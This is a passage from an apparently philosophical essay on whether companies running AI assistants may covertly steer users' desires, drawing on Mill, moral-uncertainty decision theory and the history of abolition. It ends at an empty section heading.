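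A desire that somebody has produced to get a certain result is poor evidence that the result is good, just as coached testimony is poor evidence for a lawyer's case. Mill reasoned similarly in *The Subjection of Women* (1869), where he argued that women's apparent acceptance of their position showed little about what was good for them, because men had used the whole force of education to produce it. The same reasoning applies to the new desires. If a hundred million people now want lentils because they were steered towards them, their desire is poor evidence in favour of lentils.

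Desires, however, are evidence about only some moral questions. The pleasure people take in bacon may show that bacon is good for them, at least in one respect. It doesn't show that they may kill a pig to get it, any more than a slave owner's wish for unpaid labour showed that slavery was permissible. The pig's own desires would be better evidence, and the assistant doesn't change those. Mill was asking what is good as an end, which is a separate question from what people may do to others to get it. Desires are also less reliable evidence if evolution and habit shaped them without regard to moral truth. This explanation gives the fallibilist a fairly good reason not to steer people's choice of career or friends, but a weak reason not to steer their choice about eating meat.

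### Experiments of living

Mill also thought that people could test ideas about the good by living according to them. In chapter 3 he says there should be different "experiments of living", so that people can see in practice what different ways of life are worth. Those who try them must do so at their own risk and without injuring others.

Elizabeth Anderson's influential article *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (1991) takes Mill's own life as the model of such an experiment. Mill's father brought him up on the theories of Jeremy Bentham, who held that pleasures differ only in quantity. Mill says in his *Autobiography* that from the winter of 1821, when he was fifteen, he had one object in life, to be a reformer of the world, and that he identified his own happiness with it. When he was twenty, he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he wanted came about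 at once, and realised that he would not. He became deeply depressed, and found help in Wordsworth's poetry but not in Bentham's theory.

Anderson treats this as a real test. *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living* (Schliesser, 2024) reports Anderson's argument that a conception of the good passes if it gives people an understanding of themselves that they find compelling and that explains both their crisis and their recovery. Bentham's conception failed. A fallibilist needs beliefs about the good to be able to fail in some such way, and desires matter to the test in two ways. People seldom try a way of life unless they want to, and Mill discovered that something was wrong because he stopped wanting what his theory said he should want. If an assistant had quietly restored his enthusiasm for reform, it would have cured his depression but hidden the evidence that Bentham's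 conception had failed.

Schliesser contrasts this with a more social reading by Ryan Muldoon, in which a diverse population discovers new ways of living together, and so learns what is right as well as what is good for each person. That reading would extend the argument further into morality. But experiments that people carry out themselves can be confused with experiments carried out on them. Before Mill wrote, the factory owner Robert Owen had run the Scottish village of New Lanark as what he called an experiment. He housed, educated and drilled the workers, and taught their children his own principles from an early age. The business was extremely profitable, and Owen announced that the principles were "universal, and applicable to all times, persons, and circumstances" and proposed applying them to the whole nation from the top down. Schliesser suggests that *On Liberty* is in part an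 attack on this way of thinking.

The company behind the recipe assistant could easily run an experiment like Owen's by reordering the recipes for half its users and asking everyone a year later how satisfied they were with their meals. This would show whether the steering worked and whether people minded, but not whether the new desires were better, because the steered users would judge their meals by the desires the company had given them. Mill could reject his father's experiment because he could still notice that he was unhappy and because he came across Wordsworth.

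Applying this argument to meat raises two problems. The first is Mill's condition that people experiment at their own risk. Someone who eats pork all their life also harms pigs, and their contentment in old age would not show that the pigs had no claim to live. The lives of vegetarians are more informative, since they show how much people give up by not eating meat. The second problem is that a small amount of steering might produce more variety. Most people who eat meat do so because everyone around them does, and Mill says that someone who follows a custom merely because it is the custom makes no choice. If the assistant turned a tenth of a meat-eating country against meat, there would be more ways of life to compare. The argument from experiments counts against steering only when one way of eating is crowding out the others, and it is much weaker when the main harm falls on someone outside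 the experiment.

### Desires as a reason to ask questions

The most promising explanation is that people question a doctrine when it gets in the way of something they want. This does not require desires to be evidence of anything. A man who loves bacon and is told that eating it is wicked has a reason to ask whether the argument is any good. If he has lost interest in bacon, he will probably let the argument pass.

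Mill relies on something like this when he describes how doctrines decline. While followers of a creed are fighting for its existence, they know the reasons for it and the objections to it. Once they have won, he says, teachers and learners "go to sleep at their post". He also thinks people have to hear objections from those who believe them and will do their utmost for them, not only from their own side. People rarely do their utmost for something they don't care about.

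Steering could therefore stop people from testing ideas without any censorship. Larvor points out that at Speakers' Corner in London's Hyde Park, where anyone may speak, people express themselves freely but test no ideas, because nobody is really discussing anything. After the assistant had steered people's desires, a defender of meat could still speak there, and nobody would have broken Mill's rules about free speech. But few people would want to listen, and in time few would want to speak. Mill said that the social intolerance of his own day rooted out no opinions and only made people hide them, whereas steering would be more thorough, because people who had lost the desire would have nothing to hide.

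Mill also gives a reason to think the damage could last. He denies that truth always triumphs over persecution, and says that the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther and failed every time. He thinks truth's real advantage is that people keep rediscovering it until one rediscovery comes at a favourable moment. But to rediscover it, people have to be looking for it, or at least be dissatisfied with what they have.

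A critic can say that desires distort inquiry as well as prompt it. Slave owners had a strong interest in questioning the case against slavery, and that interest led them to produce bad arguments. Mill partly accepts this, admitting that free discussion often makes partisans more sectarian, but he says that it benefits calmer bystanders who listen to both sides. His argument therefore requires only some partisans on each side, so the debate about meat might continue quite well if a tenth of the population still loved bacon.

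People can also argue for things they don't want. Parker Crutchfield, Blake Hereth's co-author, eats meat but still helped write the case for spreading an allergy to it. The Catholic Church used to appoint a "devil's advocate" to argue against each proposed saint, a practice Mill mentions with approval. A society that had lost its taste for meat could likewise appoint someone to defend eating it. Mill thought such devices were worth having where real opponents had disappeared, but he thought it absurd to give up real opponents where they already existed.

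This explanation is the strongest of those Mill suggests, because it applies equally to moral questions about others and to questions about one's own good. But it depends on a factual claim about how much moral questioning comes from frustrated desire rather than from curiosity, sympathy or principle. For example, animals cannot take part in the discussion, so the case against eating meat has always depended on people who were not arguing to satisfy their own appetites. The explanation also provides no objection to changing one person's tastes, since that would leave the public argument unchanged.

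### Mill as a defender of cultivation

Mill thought that some desires were better than others and that society should not simply leave them alone. He believed that pleasures differed in kind, and that the way to rank two of them was to ask competent judges, meaning people who had experienced both. If all or almost all of them decidedly preferred one, that was the more valuable pleasure. He said it was better to be a human being dissatisfied than a pig satisfied. He also thought that people easily lost the capacity for nobler feelings when their work and company gave them no chance to use it.

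Mill's own crisis had convinced him that feelings need an education as much as the intellect does. According to *Poetry, Pushpin and the Non-Instrumental Valuing of Nature*, reading Wordsworth led him to see the cultivation of character and sentiments as essential to a good life. He says in *On Liberty* that nobody denies that the young should be trained, and that society "does its duty" by cultivating strong feelings. Turner (2020) argues in *The Arguments of On Liberty* that improving people's character was the main aim of Mill's political thought. Mill judged governments chiefly by whether they made their citizens more virtuous, intelligent and active, and he wanted educated people to have extra votes.

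A developer could borrow a good deal from Mill, presenting itself as a panel of competent judges or saying that people who have never thought about pigs are like children in this respect. This works less well than it seems to. Competent judges compare pleasures, and most people who have tried both bacon and lentils would probably choose the bacon, but their preference for its taste doesn't settle whether eating it is wrong.

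Mill also distinguished the right to judge desires from the right to change them. *When Experiments in Living Go Awry* (Swan, 2007) discusses a passage in which Mill allows us to feel distaste, and in extreme cases contempt, for people with low tastes, but still demands that we tolerate them. He says people with exceptional gifts can claim only "freedom to point out the way", which ordinary people can then follow knowingly. By this standard, a developer may publish vegetarian recipes, describe them lovingly and explain what happens on pig farms, but may not rearrange the recipe list so that people's tastes change without their noticing why.

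Children are an exception, because an upbringing has to form some desires before the child can weigh reasons for them. Mill made another exception that looks much worse today. He limited his principle of liberty to people who could improve through free and equal discussion, and excluded what he called "backward" societies, where he thought despotism was legitimate if it aimed at improvement. Mill worked for the East India Company, which governed much of India, from 1823 to 1858. By his own argument, he should not have been confident in this exception, because the people he judged unfit for liberty had little chance to challenge that judgment. An AI company that decided its users were not ready to discuss the ethics of eating meat would be in the same position. It would have less excuse, because people who can question an assistant about a recipe can presumably also follow an argument about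 eating pigs.

According to Turner, Mill opposed interfering with people for their own good mainly because he thought competent adults were the best judges of their own interests. Modern psychology might have changed Mill's mind about that, but Turner finds it hard to imagine him giving up his commitment to social diversity, which Mill thought necessary for any progress at all. The fallibilist should therefore put more weight on what a varied population can find out than on any claim that each person is the best judge of their own interests.

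### What would hold even if the steerer were right

Some of Mill's reasons for leaving people's minds alone have nothing to do with error. Even if an opinion is wholly true, he says, people who never hear it contested will hold it as a prejudice, without understanding the grounds for it. Eventually they forget what it means, and it becomes a "dead dogma" that no longer affects how they live. Users steered by the assistant would be in a similar state. If eating meat is wrong, they would be acting rightly by avoiding it, but they could not explain why.

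Mill also defends individuality on grounds that do not depend on human error. He says that it matters what sort of people do things as well as what they do, and that someone whose desires are not their own has no more character than a steam engine. He imagines machines in human form that could build houses, fight battles and say prayers, and thinks that replacing men and women with them would be a considerable loss. These remarks would apply to people whose desires were excellent but chosen by somebody else.

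Fallibilists often bring in such reasons alongside their own, but the two kinds work differently. Let *c* be the cost of steering that arises whether or not the steerer is right, such as the loss of understanding and individuality. Steering then has the worse expected result when

*pL* + *c* > (1 − *p*)*G*,

where *p* is again the chance of error, *L* the loss from an uncorrected mistake and *G* the gain from improving sooner. Suppose that *p* is one in ten and *L* is five times *G*. Considering error alone, steering comes out ahead, because an expected gain of 0.9*G* exceeds an expected loss of 0.5*G*. Restraint wins only if *c* is more than 0.4*G*. If the steerer could not be wrong, *c* would have to exceed the whole of *G*.

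It isn't obvious that *c* is so large. Mill admits that as people improve, they will stop arguing about more and more questions, and he thinks this is good when the opinions they settle on are true. He calls the loss of argument a serious drawback, but says it does not outweigh the benefit of everyone recognising a truth. Individuality might matter more than argument, though people lose little of it when they lose a taste for pork. They would lose much more of it if an assistant went on to adjust their ambitions, friendships and sense of humour.

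Mill's account of dead dogma also complicates the fallibilist's estimate of *L*. Mill says that beliefs without grounds tend to give way before "the slightest semblance of an argument". His own upbringing seemed to bear this out. His father had used praise and blame to make him take pleasure in the general good, and Mill concluded that pleasures produced in this way wear off when a person begins to analyse them. If steered desires are equally fragile, mistaken steering might not last long, and *L* would be smaller than the fallibilist supposes. But Mill also describes creeds that survive for centuries as a crust over the mind, keeping out anything new. The two descriptions are compatible, because a belief that may collapse when challenged can still last indefinitely if nobody challenges it.

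## What moral uncertainty implies for shaping desires

The fallibilist's inequality, *pL* > (1 − *p*)*G*, multiplies the chance of a moral mistake by the harm it would do. People routinely handle factual uncertainty this way, as when an insurer multiplies the chance of a fire by the cost of rebuilding the house, but philosophers disagree about whether moral uncertainty works the same way. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, argue that it does. Fallibilists can use their theory to calculate when doubt is a reason to leave people's desires alone, and the calculation quite often shows that it isn't.

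### Expected choiceworthiness

An option's choiceworthiness, on a given moral theory, is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. To find its expected choiceworthiness, a person multiplies its choiceworthiness on each theory by their confidence in that theory, and adds up the results:

EC(*a*) = *c*₁*v*₁(*a*) + *c*₂*v*₂(*a*) + … + *c*ₙ*v*ₙ(*a*).

Here *a* is the option, *c*₁ is the person's confidence (or "credence") in theory 1, and *v*₁(*a*) is how choiceworthy *a* is if theory 1 is true. The credences add up to 1. MacAskill and colleagues hold that when people can put the theories' values on a common scale, they should choose the option with the highest total.

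Moral truths presumably could not have been otherwise, but people can still sensibly bet on such truths. Someone who hasn't worked out the thousandth digit of π should pay up to ten cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the digit is 7. MacAskill and colleagues also describe a woman named Sophie, who is certain that she shouldn't eat a person but unsure whether chickens count as persons. She can't tell whether she is missing facts about what chickens experience or a moral insight into what makes something a person. It would be bizarre if what she ought to eat for dinner depended on which of the two she was missing.

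Suppose, then, that a company runs an AI assistant that helps people write messages. By the way it words its suggestions, it could steer users towards wanting to forgive anyone who has wronged them, including people who aren't sorry. The company is 70% confident that this desire is good. It gives the other 30% to the view that the desire is bad, because people who forgive the unrepentant fail to respect themselves and other victims. Instilling the desire for good would be worth +10 if the desire is good and −20 if it is bad. (The stakes would be different for the assistant that puts people off meat.)

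The expected choiceworthiness of steering is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, and that of doing nothing is 0. So the company should steer, despite a 30% chance of doing twice as much harm as the good it hopes to do. The fallibilist's inequality gives the same result, since *pL* is 6 and (1 − *p*)*G* is 7. Doing nothing would have the higher expected choiceworthiness only if the company were less than two-thirds confident.

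### The value of finding out first

The company could also put off the decision and look into the question. MacAskill and colleagues use "moral information" to mean anything, such as an argument, experience or intuition, that ought to change a person's confidence in a basic moral claim. Its value is the expected choiceworthiness of deciding with it minus that of deciding without it, so information that could not change the decision has no value.

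Their main example is a philanthropist with $10 million to give away. The money could buy malaria nets, which would provide 100,000 years of healthy human life, or fund campaigns against battery cages, which would let 380 million hens live outside cages for about a year each. The philanthropist is 99% sure that improving the hens' lives has no moral value, and gives a 1% chance to the view that each hen's year outside a cage is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. The campaigns are therefore worth 38,000 human years in expectation, which is less than the nets. But there is a 1% chance that they are worth 3.8 million human years, so learning the truth for certain would be worth $3.7 million to the philanthropist.

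Nobody can be certain about a question like that. If the philanthropist thinks the balance of philosophical argument favours the right answer 90% of the time, studying the arguments is worth about $2.3 million. At 75% it is worth about $300,000. At 70% it is worth nothing, because the philanthropist would buy nets whichever answer the arguments favoured.

The same method applies to the company. Suppose that waiting cuts the possible gain from 10 to 9, because users go without the benefit in the meantime, and that the company has one chance, *r*, of learning the truth before it acts. If it learns the truth, it steers only if the desire is good, which is worth 0.7 × 9 = 6.3. If it learns nothing, it steers on its old confidence, which is now worth 0.7 × 9 − 0.3 × 20 = 0.3. Waiting is therefore worth

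6.3*r* + 0.3(1 − *r*) = 0.3 + 6*r*.

Waiting is worth 0.3 + 6*r*, which exceeds 1, the value of steering at once, when *r* is above about 0.12. The term 6*r* is the option value of waiting, the extra worth of keeping the choice open until more is known. If the company had to commit in advance to steering after the delay, waiting would be worth only 0.3.

Even a fairly unreliable inquiry can justify waiting. Suppose the inquiry always reaches a verdict, which is right with probability *q* whichever answer is true. A company that waits and follows the verdict has an expected value of 12.3*q* − 6, so waiting is better than steering at once if the verdict is right more than about 57% of the time. The threshold is low because the company was nearly undecided, so even weak evidence could change its decision.

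If the company could never learn anything, though, *r* would be 0 and steering at once would be the best option. Some evolutionary doubts about morality may be impossible to resolve, and such doubts give the company no reason to wait.

### Reversible steering

These figures assume that a mistake lasts for good. Now suppose that the company can reverse the change, so that an error it discovers costs 3 instead of 20, and that its chance of discovering one is *s*. Steering at once is then worth

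0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × [3*s* + 20(1 − *s*)] = 1 + 5.1*s*.

Let *r* and *s* both be 0.5. Steering at once is worth 3.55 and waiting is worth 3.3, so the company should steer first and check afterwards. Steering first avoids the loss from delay, which averages 0.7, and adds an average loss of only 0.45 from having to reverse a mistake. It is the better choice even though the company is still 30% unsure that the desire is good and still has a fair chance of finding out before it acts.

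This comparison assumes that the company gets a single inquiry, which it can hold before or after steering. If it could wait, inquire, steer and then inquire again, a mistake made after the delay would also be reversible, and waiting would win by about 4.6 to 3.55. Reversibility still weakens the case for waiting, which would win only if *r* were above about 0.2, compared with 0.12 when mistakes were permanent.

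The calculation also assumes that steering does not affect *s*. This is doubtful, because people who no longer resent an offender have less reason to ask whether they ought to forgive. If steering lowers *s* below about 0.45, waiting is better even when the company gets only one inquiry. If it lowers *s* to 0.1, steering at once is worth 1.51, less than half as much as waiting.

The company's confidence was 0.7 in every version, so its uncertainty cannot explain why waiting was better in some versions and worse in others. That depended on whether the company could reverse a mistake and whether steering made mistakes harder to find. Premise 2 of the fallibilist argument, that the steerer may be wrong, therefore gives little support to the argument's conclusion without premise 3, that large-scale steering weakens the means of finding the error.

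The example also supports less restraint than many fallibilists would like. Never steering was worth 0 and was never the best option. Sometimes the best plan was to inquire first and then steer unless the answer was unfavourable. A fallibilist who thinks the company should never steer needs a further reason, such as the loss of understanding and individuality that Mill feared. If that loss were greater than 1, permanent steering on the company's present evidence would be worse than doing nothing.

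### Rival rules

Other philosophers have proposed different rules for acting under moral uncertainty, some of which do not favour waiting. The table uses the earlier version of the example, in which mistakes are permanent and the company has an even chance of learning the truth if it waits. If the desire is bad, waiting has an expected value of −10, because the inquiry may fail, in which case the company goes on to steer.

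| Option | Value if the desire is good (credence 0.7) | Value if the desire is bad (credence 0.3) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer now | 10 | −20 | 1 |
| Wait and inquire | 9 | −10 | 3.3 |
| Never steer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The simplest rival is "my favourite theory", under which a person acts on the moral theory they find most likely. Under it, the company would steer at once because 10 is more than 9, even if a mistake were worth −2,000.

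This insensitivity to the stakes is one reason MacAskill and colleagues reject the rule. In their example, Susan must decide how to use a medicine that a human and a chimpanzee both need. She thinks it equally likely that chimpanzees matter a great deal and that they don't matter at all. Giving all the medicine to either patient is right on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while splitting it is slightly wrong on both. Splitting it seems sensible, although Susan is certain that it is wrong. Waiting is a similar compromise for the company, because people who are sure the desire is good would steer now and people who are sure it is bad would never steer.

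What the favourite-theory rule recommends also depends on how people count theories. Suppose the company notices that its 70% covers three slightly different accounts of why forgiveness is good, each with about 23% credence. The theory on which the desire is bad, with 30%, is now its favourite, so the rule forbids steering even though the company has not changed its mind about forgiveness. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the rule, suggest treating two theories as one only if a person is certain they will never face a choice on which the theories disagree. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a person's favourite theory would then have a tiny credence. Someone might give 2% to utilitarianism and 1% to each of 98 versions of a rival theory that gives extra weight to the worse off. They would have to follow utilitarianism even when all 98 versions opposed it.

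Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord's "moral parliament" handles both problems better. The decision-maker imagines a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates bargain as if each proposal's chance of passing equalled its share of the vote, so that a bare majority doesn't get everything it wants. Here 70 delegates want to steer now and 30 want never to steer. If they can't agree, there is a 70% chance of steering, which is worth 7 to the majority and −14 to the minority. Waiting is worth more to both sides (9 and −10 respectively), so they should agree to wait.

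In this simple version, the minority would agree only if the inquiry had at least a 30% chance of success. Expected choiceworthiness favours waiting whenever the chance is above about 12%, so the two rules give different answers when the chance is between these two figures. One advantage of the parliament is that its delegates never need to compare their losses with anyone else's. But the decision-maker has to invent rules for the bargaining, and different rules may lead to different decisions.

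### Comparing stakes across moral views

Expected choiceworthiness does require such comparisons. The +10 comes from one moral view and the −20 from another, and the example assumes both are on the same scale. If the −20 should really be −10, permanent steering is worth 4, and if it should be −40, −5. Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, illustrates the difficulty with the case of someone deciding whether to push one person in front of a train to save five. Utilitarians think it wrong not to push, and Kantians think it wrong to push. It is very hard to say whether letting five people die is as bad on the utilitarian view as killing one is on the Kantian view.

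Views are easier to compare when they have a lot in common. The philanthropist compared two views about hens by assuming that a year of healthy human life had the same value on both. The company could likewise ask people who hold each view how much illness or loneliness it would be worth preventing instead. MacAskill and colleagues think that many such comparisons are meaningful. They point out that people can compare even goods as different as pleasure and self-realisation in extreme cases. A woman who is unsure which of these makes a life good should obviously accept a life with almost the maximum of both, even if it means giving up one cocktail on the beach and one morning of contemplation.

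When the values of different moral views can't be meaningfully compared, MacAskill and colleagues recommend rescaling each view's values so that they have the same variance, a standard measure of spread. Of the three options in the table, waiting still scores highest after this rescaling, but only by about 1.03 to 0.82. For views that rank options without any fact about how much better one is than another, they recommend the Borda rule, a voting method in which an option earns one point for each option it beats. If the company knew only the rankings, steering now would score 1.4, waiting 1.0 and never steering 0.6. The case for waiting therefore depends on being able to say at least roughly how much each view has at stake, so a fallibilist who calls a moral mistake literally incomparably bad gives up the best reason for caution.

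### Extreme views

A different problem arises when a view has enormous stakes. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is 99% sure that utilitarianism is true, but gives 1% credence to an absolutist theory that forbids all lying. If lying is infinitely bad on that theory, then lying has infinitely negative expected choiceworthiness however small Doug's credence is, and he should let the ten people die. The company would be in the same position if it gave any credence to the view that changing someone's mind without permission is infinitely wrong.

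One response is to give such views no credence. MacAskill and colleagues reject this response because someone with zero credence in a view is certain that no evidence could make it more likely, and fallibilists have even more reason to reject it. But if the company takes every infinite view seriously, it should also give some credence to the view that leaving people unforgiving is infinitely wrong. The infinities then conflict, and the expected choiceworthiness of every option is undefined.

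MacAskill and colleagues mainly reply that the same problem arises with ordinary facts. For example, there is presumably some tiny chance that going to church leads to an infinitely good heaven. They admit that decision theorists have no wholly satisfactory answer to such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that expected-value reasoning may give too much weight to small chances of disasters like human extinction. It is some comfort that the problem isn't peculiar to moral uncertainty, but that doesn't solve it.

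A moral parliament would limit the damage by giving a view with 1% credence only one delegate in a hundred. Users of expected choiceworthiness instead have to be careful about how large they make the values they assign. Neither side can win by claiming that its outcome could last forever unless it shows why that outcome is likelier to last than the other side's. A fallibilist can argue that a mistake about desires could last forever, making *L* large enough to forbid steering however confident the steerer is, but a supporter of steering can argue that a moral improvement could also last forever, making *G* just as large.

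### Credences that vary with the option

Szabo and Modgil (2025) prove in *Accounting for Context* that expected choiceworthiness can violate the weak Pareto principle if a person's credence in a moral theory varies with the option being assessed. The principle requires the overall ranking to place one option above another whenever every moral theory does.

Their example is a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. The room on the left holds scarce insulin that could save many diabetics, and the room on the right holds an unconscious patient. The robot has 0.6 credence in act utilitarianism, on which the left room is worth 1 and the right room 0. It has 0.4 credence in a two-level utilitarianism that combines rules with calculation, on which the left room is worth 4 and the right room 3. The left room is the better choice on both theories.

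The robot has little computing power, so its estimates of consequences are unreliable. Only the two-level theory's score of 3 for the right room doesn't depend on such an estimate, because it comes from a rule about saving lives. So when the robot assesses the right room, it raises its credence in the two-level theory to about 0.87. For the left room, both theories are equally unreliable, so the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4. The left room scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2. The right room scores 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3, or about 2.61, so the robot chooses the right room.

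Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a group can do better in every category but worse overall. At the University of California, Berkeley, individual departments admitted women at higher rates than men, but the university admitted men at a higher rate overall, because more women applied to departments that were hard to get into. Szabo and Modgil conclude that the violation isn't a defect in the theory, and that methods that ignore context miss something.

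That conclusion is open to question. The robot's real doubt is whether the blockade will last, which is a question of fact. It could account for this by changing its estimate of how much good the insulin will do on each theory, without changing its credences in the theories. If it uses the same credences for every option, the violation cannot occur, because an option that is worth more on every theory also has a higher weighted average. The calculations about forgiveness avoid the violation because the company uses 0.7 and 0.3 for every option. The violation could occur if the company trusted one moral view when assessing steering and another when assessing restraint.

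### Whether moral doubt matters at all

Some philosophers think all these calculations rest on a mistake. *Running Risks Morally* (Weatherson 2014) compares two women who are each almost certain that what they are about to do is fine. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for an unmarked bottle that probably contains syrup but might contain arsenic. Martha has read the biology and the philosophy and concluded that she may eat a steak. In the story, the bottle does contain syrup and eating steak is permissible. Weatherson thinks that Carla does something seriously wrong if she uses the bottle, but that Martha does nothing wrong by eating the steak.

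Weatherson's reason concerns Martha's motive. If she refuses the steak only because eating it might be wrong, she is acting from a wish to do the right thing, whatever that turns out to be. She isn't acting for the cow's sake, because she has already decided that its interests don't outweigh her dinner. The philosopher Michael Smith called the wish to do the right thing, whatever it is, a fetish, because good people care about honesty, justice and their friends, not about rightness as such.

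The objection doesn't fit the company very well, because the company hesitates out of concern that people who forgive too readily may lose their self-respect, which is the sort of thing Smith thinks good people care about. MacAskill and colleagues make this point about doubts over particular values, such as whether kindness matters more than honesty. Sepielli (2016), in *Moral uncertainty and fetishistic motivation*, denies both that acting on moral doubts requires a concern with rightness as such and that such a concern is bad. He adds that the quality of a person's motives does not settle whether moral doubts should affect what they do. That seems correct, since a surgeon who washes her hands only from fear of a lawsuit still ought to wash them.

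Ignoring doubts about value also sometimes looks reckless. MacAskill and colleagues describe Charlie, who believes that only pleasure makes a life go well but isn't certain. He can plug himself into a machine that will make his life feel slightly more pleasant, but he will lose all real friendship and achievement. Even if Charlie is right about pleasure, it would be foolish of him to risk so much for a slightly more pleasant life.

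Weatherson also makes an observation that applies even if moral doubts do matter. Martha has a safe option, because nobody thinks it wrong to eat tofu. A legislator who bans meat has no such option, since the ban may wrongly restrict millions of people. A company that steers its users resembles the legislator more than it resembles Martha. Its doubts about meat may be a good reason for its staff to eat less of it, but they are not, in the same way, a reason to change what other people want. (Leaving users alone isn't perfectly safe either, because inaction is also a choice.)

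Harman argues that if people ought to act on their moral credences, then someone who is certain of a terrible moral view ought to act on it and is blameless for doing so. Harman's example is Max, who works for a Mafia family and sincerely believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people to protect the family's finances, yet is plainly to blame. Harman concludes that a person's moral beliefs usually make no difference to what they ought to do, which depends instead on the moral truth and their beliefs about the non-moral facts. Harman calls this view "Actualism".

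Bob's case is harder for defenders of expected choiceworthiness. Bob has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he taught her twin brother. After hearing some conservative speeches, he is 10% confident that it is gravely wrong to teach a woman to drive. If the supposed wrong is grave enough, expected choiceworthiness implies that he shouldn't teach Sue. But Bob should obviously keep his promise, and Sue would be right to resent him if he didn't.

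In *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, Sepielli replies to Harman that the relevant probabilities are the ones a person's evidence supports, which may differ from the person's confidence. Max's certainty doesn't excuse him if his evidence gives him no good reason for it, and a few speeches are poor evidence that women shouldn't drive. MacAskill and colleagues also deny that certainty alone excuses anyone, though they think it matters whether a person has honestly tried to find the truth. Harman would answer that some people do think hard about morality and still reach dreadful conclusions. Sepielli's reply therefore works best if the evidence against such conclusions is widely available. It also makes the company's case harder, because the company has to show that its 0.7 reflects good evidence and not just its staff's opinions.

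Hedden (2016) argues that people can in principle discover moral facts, unlike many other facts, so moral ignorance is arguably no excuse. But discovering them may still take decades. For a company that has to decide this year, the possibility of discovering them later is, if anything, a reason to let people keep looking.

If Harman is right, the chance that the company is wrong about forgiveness gives it no reason for restraint. It ought to do whatever the moral truth requires, given what it knows about its assistant's effects. But part of the fallibilist argument still holds. The company can know, as a non-moral fact, that its users will stop questioning a desire once the assistant has instilled it. If it is in fact morally important that people can find and correct their mistakes, then even on Harman's view the company ought to take that effect into account, however sure it is about forgiveness.

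## Whether mass shaping of desires could freeze moral progress

Whether the forgiveness company should wait depended largely on how likely people were to discover a mistake once the assistant had changed their desires. Premise 3 of the fallibilist argument is that large-scale steering makes such discoveries less likely. This is a factual claim about how societies notice their moral errors, so history, experiments and mathematical models are all relevant to it.

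### How people stopped accepting slavery

Moral progress is change for the better in moral beliefs, desires or practices. For a realist, this means they move closer to the moral truth, so a society can change greatly without progressing. The usual example of progress is the abolition of slavery. Anderson (2013), in *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, notes that belief in a right not to be enslaved became a nearly worldwide consensus during the nineteenth century, and that most people today think this was moral learning.

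Anderson asks how we could know this without assuming that our present beliefs are right. Anderson's (2023) answer, in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, is to look at how the change came about. If people changed their minds through a process of learning, such as correcting a bias or trying out a new way of living, we have some reason to think the result is an improvement. Anderson is a pragmatist, but realists can use the same test by treating a good process as evidence of moral truth, much as a careful count is evidence of who won an election.

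The process that ended slavery seems to have happened only once. Christopher Brown, a historian who has studied how opposition to slavery began, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that people in many civilisations questioned slavery, and enslaved people periodically fought it, but nobody sustained a moral campaign against it until the British abolitionist movement of the 1700s. If abolition had been inevitable, we would expect several independent movements, so that another could have succeeded if the British one had failed.

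Some early opponents of slavery had desires that their neighbours found bizarre. Benjamin Lay, a Quaker who had seen plantation slavery in Barbados, moved to Pennsylvania in the 1730s and refused to eat or wear anything slaves had produced. In 1738 he took a hollowed-out book containing a bladder of red juice to a Quaker meeting, stabbed it with a sword and spattered the people nearby. The Quakers disowned him. Twenty years later, the Philadelphia Quakers resolved to discipline members who bought or sold slaves. In 1791, after Parliament had rejected a motion to end the slave trade, many British people gave up sugar from the West Indies.

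The enslaved wanted slavery to end more than anyone else did. In 1791 those in the French colony of Saint-Domingue revolted, and in 1804 the colony became independent as Haiti. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, describes how Haiti, Jamaica and the United States experimented with free labour after emancipation. By contesting the terms of their work, freed people helped decide what everyone else came to understand by freedom. Moody-Adams, in *Making Space for Justice*, similarly treats social movements, from abolitionism to Black Lives Matter, as sources of constructive moral inquiry as well as political action.

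Anderson (2015) argues that traditional philosophical arguments, including the Golden Rule, did little to overcome the moral biases that racism and inequality had entrenched in the United States. The fallibilist needs something like this to be true, because if arguments alone had ended slavery, they could still expose any mistake after an assistant changed what people wanted. If Anderson is right, societies find their mistakes partly because some people badly want things that their neighbours don't, and steering could remove those desires.

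The same history is a problem for defenders of restraint, who rely on argument to change people's minds. If arguments did little to end slavery, they may also do little to correct whatever moral mistakes we are making now.

### An assistant in 1800

Suppose that people in Britain in 1800 had AI assistants whose makers steered users towards the desires that respectable people approved of. Slavery was legal throughout Britain's Caribbean colonies, and Parliament had voted down abolition several times. Many respectable people thought the slave trade regrettable but feared that ending it would ruin the colonies and help France.

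The assistant could have helped slavery persist without making anyone love it. It would have reassured a woman who felt uneasy about slave-grown sugar and given her recipes that used it. It would have gradually steered a young man who longed to join the abolitionists towards a less controversial charity. If enslaved people had had assistants too, these would have encouraged them to be patient. In 1851 the American doctor Samuel Cartwright described the wish to run away from slavery as a mental illness, which he called "drapetomania". An assistant that took its view of healthy desires from doctors like him might have tried to cure people of that wish.

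Mass shaping of desires could have weakened the British campaign against the slave trade without anyone censoring a pamphlet or banning a meeting. Parliament could still have debated the trade in 1807, when it voted to end it, but the campaign would have had less money and fewer members, and those members would have cared less.

The assistant would also have done some good, since respectable opinion in 1800 rightly opposed drunkenness and theft. But the people who held that opinion could not have told which parts of it were sound just by consulting it.

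A defender of steering can reply that the makers might have followed the abolitionists instead. Slavery might then have ended decades earlier, sparing a vast number of people, so *G*, the gain from improving sooner in the fallibilist's inequality, would be enormous. Whether the example counts for or against steering therefore depends on who would have controlled the assistant. In 1800 the people rich enough to build one would have included many who had invested in sugar, and any company with millions of customers has a commercial reason not to contradict opinions that most of them respect.

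Someone could also reply that we know better than people did in 1800, so an assistant that followed respectable opinion today would do much less harm than one would have done then.

### Whether we are likely to be wrong too

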